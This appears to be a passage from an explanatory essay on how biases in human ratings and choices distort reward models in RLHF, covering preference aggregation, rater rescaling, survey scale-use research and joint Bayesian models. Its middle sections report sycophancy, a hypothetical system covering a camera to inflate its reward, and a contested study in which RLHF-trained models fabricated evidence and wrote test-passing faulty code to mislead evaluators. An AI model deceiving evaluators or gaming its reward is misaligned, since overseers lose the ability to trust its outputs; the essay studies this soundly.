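Everyone who values X at 10 values Y at 3, so 60% of people prefer X to Y. X is also worth more than twice as much on average. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, while X beats Z only 60%, and this difference is enough for the model to rank Y first. If the developers had left Z out, the model would have ranked X first. Halpern and colleagues warn of a related problem with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases in the data can change the scores of the other answers.

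Asking people for choices avoids the rating scale, but Borda count can still compress large differences in value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals the share of options that a person ranks below it, averaged over everyone. An option that one person values at 10 therefore counts as much as an option that another values at 1,000, if each is that person's favorite. This is the rank rule from Parducci's range-frequency theory, applied by the fitting method instead of the person answering.

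Ignoring the intensity of preferences has some advantages. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If hidden context spreads each option's value around its average in the same way, the model also usually ranks the options correctly by average value.

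In other cases, a minority may lose something important. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave them out, so poorer students miss advice they badly need while the majority avoids only a small annoyance.

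A better way of fitting the choices would not solve this in general. Suppose half of a population values an option 3 points above the alternative and half values it 1 point below, for an average of +1. In another population, half values it 1 point above and half values it 3 points below, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly when they choose, so even unlimited data on these choices could not show which population is better off on average with the option.

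Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for this effect in reward models trained on a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. But they had used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, because the standard could be inferred from the original prompts. The effect would probably be smaller without that change.

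### Why optimization makes the errors worse

A flawed score does limited damage when people use it only to sort existing items. But in RLHF, developers train a system to produce new responses that score high, and some of these score high because of the flaws.

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus a shared bias, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average will then typically have about 2 points more bias than average. The harder developers search for high scores, the more bias they will find along with the quality.

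The search can also end at the wrong option. Hadfield-Menell describes options numbered from 0 to 1, where an option's average value equals its number. Everyone agrees about the options below 0.8. Above 0.8, each option is worth double its number half the time and nothing the other half. The best option on average is 1, but the learned score peaks just below 0.8, so a system that maximizes it would stop there.

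Halpern and colleagues explain how training magnifies small errors in the scores. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly developers push towards high scores. Suppose two responses are equally likely before training, but an error makes their scores differ by 0.1. After training, the odds favor the wrong response by about 1.1 to 1 if β is 1, and by about 148 to 1 if β is 50.

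People disagree about how serious this is. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their answers will predict the errors too. He thinks perfectly maximizing those answers would be deadly. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value in a few places. The other replies that a small error would be fine if it stayed small everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want.

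Scale compression fits this reply, because the errors it causes are largest for extreme outcomes. In the earlier example, A gets 10 rating points for each unit of value and C gets only 0.1. A system that can bring about extreme outcomes would therefore rely on the ratings where they are least accurate, though this does not show that the result would be deadly.

### The like button

Steiner describes a failure that can occur even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad by clicking a "like button", and a model learns to predict the clicks. Ordinarily, people click when something good has happened, but they would also click if someone covered the camera with a picture of something good. A perfect predictor of clicks would give that outcome a high score. A system that maximized the score could therefore raise it by covering the camera, and this would work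 more reliably the more accurately the model predicted clicks.

Developers can't catch this error by showing people the result, because people approve of the picture over the camera. That check works only when a model gives a high score to something people would reject on sight. Steiner contrasts the click predictor with a model that represents people as fallible agents with beliefs and desires. Such a model might predict clicks less accurately, but it could represent the difference between a good outcome and one that merely gets a click.

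The evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this kind of failure is mixed. Some forms of sycophancy, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, can grow stronger after RLHF. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational, and it is often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models either argued for one of two answers to a question about a long story or wrote a short program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people mostly checked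 programs with a few simple tests of their own.

After RLHF, people approved of the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
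| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward models never saw the stories and so could not check the answers. The models being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so a persuasive guess was often the best they could produce.

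Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the original result as a whole. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges.

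In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, members of the original team wrote that they had withheld the stories to imitate judges with no time to read long documents. They maintained that the deception was unintended. The design may have been deliberate, but the reward models still could not check the answers about stories, so those results probably overstate how much RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

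## How much can rescaling the answers or changing the questions repair?

The cheapest repair keeps the questions and the preference model as they are and only rescales each person's answers. It treats a rating as a straight-line function of the score that the model gives a response:

rating = slope × score + offset

Once developers have estimated both numbers for each annotator, they can allow for generous raters and for those who use more of the scale.

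### Correcting each rater separately

Most annotators give too few ratings for reliable estimates of two numbers. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) addresses this with *shrinkage*, a standard statistical technique that pulls unreliable individual estimates towards the average.

The procedure starts with a reward model trained on everyone's choices, which scores each response. For each rater, Raj fits the line that best predicts that person's ratings from the scores. The fitted slopes and offsets differ between raters partly because of habit and partly by chance. Raj therefore takes the variance of the estimates across raters and subtracts the part that chance would produce. The remainder, τ², estimates how much the raters really differ. The last step blends each rater's own estimate with the average:

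blended estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the variance due to chance in the estimate of a rater's offset, and it falls as the rater gives more ratings. In the PRISM dataset, the real offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100, and single ratings scattered around the line by about 23.5 points. With those figures, the estimate of a rater's own offset gets a weight of about 56% after six ratings and 91% after fifty.

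Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by fitting it to four fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

| Method | Error in predicted ratings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No rescaling | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

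The full method cut the error by 8.58% compared with a single line shared by all raters. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% for conversations that the fit had not included. Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters. With only about three ratings per person, the method did worse than the shared line, so Raj recommends waiting until a rater has given five ratings.

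Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the scores so that they contained no information about the responses. The method mostly learned that some people give high scores. This is useful when developers average ratings from different people, because a response rated by generous people would otherwise look too good. But if one person rates both responses in a pair, the offset cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

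A positive slope can't change the order of a pair either, because multiplying two scores by the same positive number and adding the same constant leaves the higher one higher. The model predicted 68.34% of choices correctly both before and after the correction. Raj does report larger gains from then relabeling the training pairs with the corrected scores and training new language models on them. Accuracy on the choices of people left out of training rose by about 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another. Since rescaling can't reorder a person's pairs, some of this gain may come from replacing noisy human choices with labels based on the reward model's scores.

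The method also reduced the error on the harm ratings in PluriHarms by 9.66%. On MultiPref, a dataset with a five-point scale, the improvement was only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. The formula assumes normally distributed variation, an assumption that fits a five-point scale badly.

Rescaling failed worst on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on five qualities without identifying the raters. Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. Rescaling cut the error for coherence by 42% when the reward model was a version of Phi-3-medium trained to predict coherence, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The predictions of the last two models barely varied, which makes it hard to fit a line to them, though Raj does not claim that this caused the failures. These results are weak evidence about rating habits because the qualities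 are not real raters, but they suggest rescaling can make a poor reward model worse.

A more basic problem is that the slope can mean several things. Raj acknowledges that slopes in PRISM differ mainly because raters value different things. Someone with a steep slope may use more of the scale, care more about the differences, or share the tastes that the reward model has learned. Developers don't need to separate these explanations to predict ratings. To recover desires, however, they would have to run the formula backwards, subtracting the offset and dividing by the slope, which would erase real differences between raters along with their habits in using the scale.

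### Giving everyone the same thing to rate

Researchers can better separate people's answering habits from their opinions by having everyone rate something whose true level is the same for all of them. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, did this with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people.

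Researchers asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Participants then used the same scale to rate how much say five imaginary people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. One of these, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and looks likely to win. Another, Moses, cannot vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

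A person's answers about Alison and Moses show how that person uses the scale. If the answers are numbers and there are two vignettes, the correction is

corrected answer = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Suppose one woman gives herself 60, Moses 40 and Alison 80. Her corrected answer is 0.5, because she put herself halfway between Moses and Alison. A man who gives himself 50, Moses 10 and Alison 50 gets a corrected answer of 1. His rating is lower than the woman's, but his corrected answer is higher because he thinks he has as much say as Alison.

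Before the correction, the 430 Chinese participants reported having more say than the 551 Mexican participants, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese participants had rated their own say below that of Moses. The samples came from only a few provinces in each country, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

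The method rests on two assumptions. The first, *response consistency*, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. It fails if, for example, someone requires more influence to say that they have "a lot of say" than to say that Moses does. The second, *vignette equivalence*, is that everyone perceives the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report economists' doubts about the second assumption, which are that readers may feel different degrees of empathy for the imaginary person or fill in missing details from their own lives.

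Developers of AI systems could use this method by asking every annotator to score the same few reference responses. But vignette equivalence is harder to defend for desires than for political influence. Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him, whereas a blunt reply may really be worth more to one annotator than to another. The correction would then treat that difference in taste as a difference in how they use the scale.

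Benjamin and colleagues partly avoid this problem with *calibration questions* about things unrelated to well-being, such as how dark a circle is. People answer them on the same 0-to-100 slider they use to rate their happiness. The researchers asked 3,358 online workers 18 calibration questions, some of them vignettes. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's. Two numbers, a "shifter" (the offset) and a "stretcher" (the slope), could therefore describe how a person uses the scale relative to the average respondent.

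These habits carried over to the questions about well-being. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher well-being. About three fifths of the variation in how people used the scales applied across topics. The rest was specific to particular topics, so questions about circles could not measure the part specific to happiness.

To check their correction, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height on the slider and also to give it in ordinary units. The two answers matched more closely after the correction. With so few calibration questions, the estimates for individuals were still noisy and biased, so the researchers corrected statistics for whole groups instead. Removing both random error and differences in scale use cut the variance of well-being by more than half. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic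 characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

### The bend that every rater shares

All these methods compare people with one another, so they miss any distortion that people have in common. Take again the woman for whom outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, 10 and 1,000, and who rates them by the formula 10 + 30·log₁₀(value). A second rater has the same desires but uses half as much of the scale, following the formula 5 + 15·log₁₀(value). Developers can standardize the ratings by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

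| Outcome | Value to both | First rater | Second rater | Standardized rating, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 5 | −1.07 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 20 | −0.27 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 1.34 |

The two raters now agree perfectly, but their ratings still put the gap between B and C at twice the gap between A and B, when it is really 110 times as large. Anchors leave the same error, because if A and C were the two vignettes, the formula would place B a third of the way from A to C for both raters, when its true position is less than 1% of the way. Calibration questions have the same limit because Benjamin and colleagues measure everyone against the average respondent, whose ratings may also be distorted.

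A developer who judged the repair by how well the raters agreed would think it had worked completely. The developer would need to know the true spacing of some of the things people rated to detect the bend.

### Do ordered answers settle which group is better off?

Economists who study happiness have argued for years about how much an unknown bend matters. Their surveys often offer three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which researchers typically number 1, 2 and 3 so they can compare the averages of different groups. But Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which group is happier on average.

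Suppose everyone in one group answers "pretty happy", while in another group 60% answer "not too happy" and 40% answer "very happy". With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the first group averages 2 and the second 1.8. If "very happy" is really worth 4, the second group averages 2.2 and ranks higher. Both sets of scores keep the three answers in the same order, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either set. The ranking would hold under every scoring that keeps this order only if one group had at least as large a share of people above "not too happy" and at least as large a share at "very happy".

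Many researchers try to avoid arbitrary scores by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group and estimating its mean and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this determines which group is happier on average only if both groups have the same variance. Suppose happiness, h, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Measuring happiness as e^h instead of h keeps every person in the same order. The average of e^h in a normal distribution is e^(mean + variance/2), so A's average becomes e^1.5, or about 4.5, and B's becomes e^1.625, or about 5.1. B now ranks higher because the new measure stretches the top of the scale, where the more varied group has more people. If the group with the higher mean is also the more varied one, a measure that stretches the bottom can reverse the ranking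 instead.

Bond and Lang applied this argument to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all nine, using transformations they consider plausible.

One reply is to compare medians, since stretching a scale never changes which group's middle person ranks higher. But medians do not measure how much better off anyone is, so they would not help a developer weigh a large benefit to a few people against a small benefit to many. Another proposal is to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from the boundary between two answers, so response times contain information about where people stand within a category.

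The most practical reply is to measure how unevenly people space the answers on a scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the eleven possible answers along a line so that the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarized the results with an index that is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale.

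Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the index averaged 0.17 after adjustments for effort and for people who had meant to space the answers equally. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. The index would be about 0.51 if value doubled with every step up the scale. This evidence suggests that people use life satisfaction scales unevenly, but much less so than in the logarithmic example.

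Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalyzed 73 economics papers on well-being, with about 28,000 estimated effects. About 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible bend, compared with about 60% if any bend was allowed. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse. The relative sizes of effects changed more easily than their signs. The effects of unemployment and income usually kept their sign, but estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job varied widely even with modest bends. Training an AI system also depends on such relative sizes.

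The scales people use for desires may not be as straight. Placing answers along a line is itself a survey task, and people may not know how they use a scale. Another method avoids this problem by comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, and it gave an index of 0.14. But nearly all adults' heights lie within a factor of two of each other, and even a logarithm is almost straight over such a narrow range. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people rate things that differ much more, such as a stubbed toe and a friend's death.

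### Asking a different question

If the scale causes the problem, the simplest change is to tell people how to use it. Kaiser and Lepinteur told a random subset of participants to treat the steps on a life satisfaction scale as equal. They then compared the two groups' answers to estimate how far people normally depart from equal steps, and got an index of 0.12. The instruction made only a modest difference. This could mean that people already used the scale almost evenly, or that those who did not were unable to follow the instruction. People who have never noticed that they use the steps unevenly may believe they have corrected this when they haven't.

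Asking people to choose between pairs of options removes the offset, slope and bend in how they use a rating scale, but it also loses much of the information about how strongly they want things.

Trade-off questions are meant to keep this information. A researcher could ask the woman in the example what chance of getting C would be as good to her as getting B for certain. If she answered 1%, the researcher could correctly infer that C is worth 100 times as much to her as B. If she found small probabilities hard to judge and answered 3%, the inferred ratio would be about 33, which is still much closer to the truth than the ratio of 2.5 implied by her ratings of 100 and 40.

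A ratio question would ask how many times better C is than B, as in Stevens's magnitude estimation. The answer has no ceiling, but people may distort large numbers in their own ways. Prices have no ceiling either, yet the amounts people offered to pay in the bird survey barely rose with the number of birds. Trade-off questions therefore have their own response process, though stated payments did correct some mistakes in Whitfill and Slocum's small test.

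### Training people to fit the model

Developers can try to change how people answer so that the model's assumptions become true, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. In a typical version, each move subtracts a point, a coin adds a point, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned the scoring, then watched pairs of short clips and chose the better path in each pair.

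There are at least two sensible ways to choose between two clips. One is to compare the points each vehicle earns during the clip, which is what most RLHF methods assume people do. The other is to compare the best final score each vehicle could still reach, including points it could earn after the clip ends. The two rules give different answers when, for example, one vehicle picks up a coin but drives away from the destination while the other drives straight toward the destination.

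The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant number beside each clip, training people to calculate it, or rewording the question. The table shows how many choices each rule predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for the group that the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

| Intervention | Points during the clip | Best possible final score |
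|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training, then choosing in the same game | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training, then choosing in a new game | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Displaying the number worked for both rules, but developers could not do this in practice because they would already need to know people's desires. Training is more realistic. It also worked for both rules in the same game, but only for the simpler rule in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired people out, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating.

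The researchers reworded "Which path do you prefer?" as either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a clear effect. In a variant of the game with random events, a question designed to promote one rule moved people significantly towards a different one. Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict.

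These figures come from groups of only nine or ten people, except in the display experiment, which had about 40 per group. The statistical tests counted every choice separately, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The trained groups also saw a reworded question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the rewording may explain some of their improvement.

Better conformity usually led to better reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how well a vehicle would perform in the game if it followed that function. Most of the interventions improved its performance. The exception was training people to count points and then testing them in the same game. Their choices fitted the rule much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them performed worse. The researchers attribute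 this to identifiability, meaning that comparing points in short clips may leave several different reward functions equally plausible.

Because the researchers assigned the points, they knew what participants were supposed to want and could tell them when a practice answer was wrong. Nobody can give annotators that feedback about their own desires. Training can also push people towards a rule they do not accept. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned in the original game, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught to consider the best final score averaged 6.3, while those taught to count points averaged 4.2. The choices of the group taught to count points had therefore become more predictable partly because they were applying a rule they did not fully agree with.

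## How can evidence from outside the survey reveal reporting errors?

Raters may all use the rating scale in the same nonlinear way. To detect this, a modeller needs separate evidence of how strongly people want things, such as which gambles they accept. An intermediate model can combine this evidence with the survey answers.

### The joint model

The model has three groups of unknowns. The first, u, lists the person's desires, with one number for each outcome (the d of the earlier formulas). The second, θ, describes how the person turns desires into survey answers, for example through the offset, slope and bend of their response curve. The third, φ, describes how they turn the same desires into other behaviour, including how often they pick the worse option by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of values once the modeller has seen the data:

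P(u, θ, φ | reports, behaviour) ∝ P(u) · P(θ) · P(φ) · P(reports | u, θ) · P(behaviour | u, φ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The modeller calculates the right-hand side for every combination, then scales the values so that they add up to 1. These scaled values form the *joint posterior*.

The first three factors are *priors*, which express how plausible each value seemed before the data. A modeller who knows Stevens's work on loudness might give a higher prior to response curves that flatten near the top. The last two factors are *likelihoods*. P(reports | u, θ) is the probability that someone with desires u and response habits θ would give exactly these survey answers, and P(behaviour | u, φ) is the equivalent for everything else the person did. Each observation multiplies its likelihood by the probability of that observation under the candidate values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences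 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same kind of formula to language models' choices, gives the example of a player who contributes four units. If a candidate set of values made that move 30% likely, the move multiplies the likelihood by 0.3.

The desires u appear in both likelihoods, but θ appears only in the first and φ only in the second. With ratings alone, a change in θ could offset a change in u, so the form could not distinguish the two people who gave a broken leg 40 out of 100. Other behaviour can separate u from θ, because how someone uses rating scales doesn't affect which gamble they take. If the person's choices would be very improbable given the desires that an even scale implies, the posterior moves towards a bent scale.

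The modeller estimates the desires alone by summing the posterior over all values of θ and φ. The uncertainty in this estimate then includes any uncertainty about the person's habits.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, once u is fixed, errors in the answers are unrelated to errors in the behaviour. This assumption would fail if, for example, a mistaken belief about what an AI system is doing distorted a rating and a choice in the same direction. Both sources would then support the same wrong estimate of u.

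### What two gambles reveal

The second likelihood needs a rule for how desires lead to choices. The usual one is noisy rationality, which the Bradley-Terry formula applies to pairs of responses. For any number of options, it can be written as

P(choosing an option) ∝ e^(α × expected value of the option)

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. α measures reliability. When α is zero the person chooses at random, and as α grows they pick the best option more often. As *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out for a similar model, doubling every value and halving the reliability leaves every choice probability unchanged. The modeller therefore has to choose a unit of value, and the natural one here is the value of outcome B.

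Take again the woman who rates B at 40 and C at 100. A researcher who does not know her desires offers her some gambles. She prefers a 2% chance of C to B for certain, but she would rather have B than a 0.5% chance of C. If she chooses by expected value and makes no mistakes, the first choice means that C is worth more than 50 times as much as B, and the second that it is worth less than 200 times as much. Her ratings, taken at face value, put the ratio at 2.5. (A different theory of how people weigh gambles would give different limits.)

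These limits also constrain her response curve. Suppose it is logarithmic, so that each tenfold rise in value adds the same number of points. The 60 points between B and C correspond to a value ratio of between 50 and 200, so a tenfold rise adds between 26 and 35 points (60 divided by the base-10 logarithm of each ratio). The true figure in this example is 30.

The researcher can now correct the respondent's rating of outcome D, which she has never had the chance to choose. She rates D at 70, halfway between B and C. If her ratings follow a logarithmic curve, D is worth between √50 and √200 times as much as B, or about 7 to 14 times. Taking her ratings at face value would have given 1.75 times.

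The correction depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the gambles. If her ratings instead grew as a power of the value, the same four facts would imply that D is worth about 11 to 25 times as much as B. The researcher could decide between the two curves by offering her gambles on D.

Real people also make mistakes, so the posterior weighs possible ratios instead of ruling them out. Suppose α is 3 when B counts as one unit, which means that she picks an option worth one unit more about 95% of the time. Three possible ratios then make her two choices more or less probable:

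| Value of C compared with B | She takes the 2% chance | She refuses the 0.5% chance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 100 times | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| 1,000 times | almost 100% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With a suitable response curve, each of these ratios fits her ratings equally well. The two choices alone multiply the odds of a ratio of 100, relative to a ratio of 2.5, by about 15. If she were much less reliable, each choice would be weaker evidence, and the researcher would need more of them.

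### Using inaccurate answers

Economists have combined surveys with real choices since at least 1990, when Charles Manski worked out what people's stated intentions imply about the range of their later behaviour. Many later methods assume a tight link between answers and choices, for example that people misjudge their future choices only because they lack information. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, assume much less. In their model, the same hidden traits drive a person's answers and choices, and different traits lead to different answers, but the answers can otherwise be wrong in any way.

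In their example, one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of taking a job in every scenario the survey describes, while another reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay. The researcher can then compare the actual choices of people who answered alike.

Méango and colleagues applied this to retirement. In 2016, an American survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and whether they worked. The stated probabilities implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices and the combined method both implied a smaller effect. Under the paper's assumptions, people's predictions about themselves caused more error here than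 hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy workers.

The method works best when the same people answer the survey and make the choices. Otherwise, it usually yields only a range of possible effects. A developer who has ratings from paid annotators and usage records from ordinary customers would face this problem.

### When choices are biased too

The woman with the gambles made only random mistakes, but other behaviour can contain systematic errors, as ratings do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, included two of these, false beliefs and inconsistent preferences over time, in the second likelihood.

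For the second, they used *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a result by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k equal to 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, the person switches to the $100, because it is now available immediately. A "naive" person does not foresee such switches, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around them.

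Evans and colleagues imagined a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one example, the walker heads for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. This route is odd whichever place the walker prefers, because another donut shop was closer to the start. It makes sense if the walker is naive, preferring the café from a distance but giving in to temptation up close. Their program uses the route to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and reliability. In the resulting posterior, these factors depend on one another. If the walker is naive, for instance, the café must be worth more than the donuts, but not so much more that the walker would have resisted them.

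In the most informative case, the walker eats donuts on two of three walks and on the third takes a detour around a donut shop to reach the café. Under a model that allows for random mistakes but not temptation, the inference is that the walker prefers donuts and the detour was a random mistake. The full model, which also allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. That probability is higher if the modeller starts out more confident that the walker rarely makes random mistakes.

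The researchers compared these conclusions with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information and had favored the café before rated temptation or its avoidance as the best explanation. Two further groups, of 31 and 40 people, wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three most common types of explanation matched the model's top three, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

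These results suggest that the model infers preferences from behaviour much as people do, although 54% of 50 people is hard to distinguish from an even split. They can't show that either inference is correct, because the walker is imaginary. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses. Their data contain only behaviour, but if a real walker said "I wish I ate fewer donuts", the joint model could use that remark as a report and check it against the routes.

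### When the other options affect the choice

Another systematic error depends on which options people are offered. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer a trip to London, both with free coffee. If 40% choose London with coffee once a trip to London without coffee is added, the added option has made London with coffee more attractive. The basic Bradley-Terry formula can't account for this increase, because it assumes an added option can only take choices away from the others.

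De Peuter and colleagues explain such effects with a model of a person who has stable desires but doesn't know them exactly. The person roughly estimates each option's total value and also compares the options feature by feature, noticing which is cheaper or larger. They occasionally make mistakes in these comparisons, and two amounts that are close enough seem equal to them. They then choose the option that looks best given both kinds of evidence. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it on one feature, which gives the person a reason to think London with coffee is a good option.

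The exact probabilities take too long to calculate, so the researchers trained one neural network to estimate how valuable the options would seem to such a person and another to estimate what the person would choose. They then inferred both the desires and the settings for slips and margins from four sets of human choices. The table shows each method's error in predicting choices it had not seen, measured by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The second method learns context effects directly from data, without a theory of what causes them.

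| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Learned context effects | Cognitive model | Cognitive model plus learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined method did best or tied for best on every set except cars, where the researchers suspect they had too few examples to train the first network.

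The voting district data allowed a stronger test because, besides people's choices of which of two districts looked more compact, it included separate rankings of six larger sets of districts by small groups. De Peuter and colleagues inferred values from the choices alone and compared them with the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cognitive model matched the rankings best, at 0.622, followed by the combination at 0.525, the learned context effects at 0.286 and Bradley-Terry at 0.162.

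The learned effects predicted the district choices better than the cognitive model did, but the values they recovered agreed far less with the rankings. A model can therefore predict one kind of answer well without recovering the values behind it. The test is small, though, and it concerns judgements of shape rather than desires. Every method that allowed for context needed constraints on its error settings before it gave sensible values, so the priors mattered a good deal.

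The cognitive model helps most when data are scarce. In a replay of the property data from 75 people, a program chose up to 25 informative questions for each person. From the first answer onwards, both versions of the cognitive model predicted the person's remaining choices better than the other methods. Applying the model to chatbots would be harder, because annotators have to read and interpret long responses before they can compare them. De Peuter and colleagues leave that part for future work.

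### One trusted signal for many behaviours

Large online services record too many kinds of behaviour for anyone to build a psychological theory of each. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, suggest choosing one signal whose meaning is fairly clear, which they call an *anchor*, and using it to interpret the rest. For Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

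A simple version shows how the anchor works. Assume that half of all notifications are valuable to the user and that, once value is fixed, each behaviour is independent of the others. Notifications that drew a "See less often" are then a fair sample of the worthless ones. For any other behaviour, such as a reply,

P(valuable | reply) = 1 − 0.5 × (share with a reply among "See less often" ÷ share with a reply overall)

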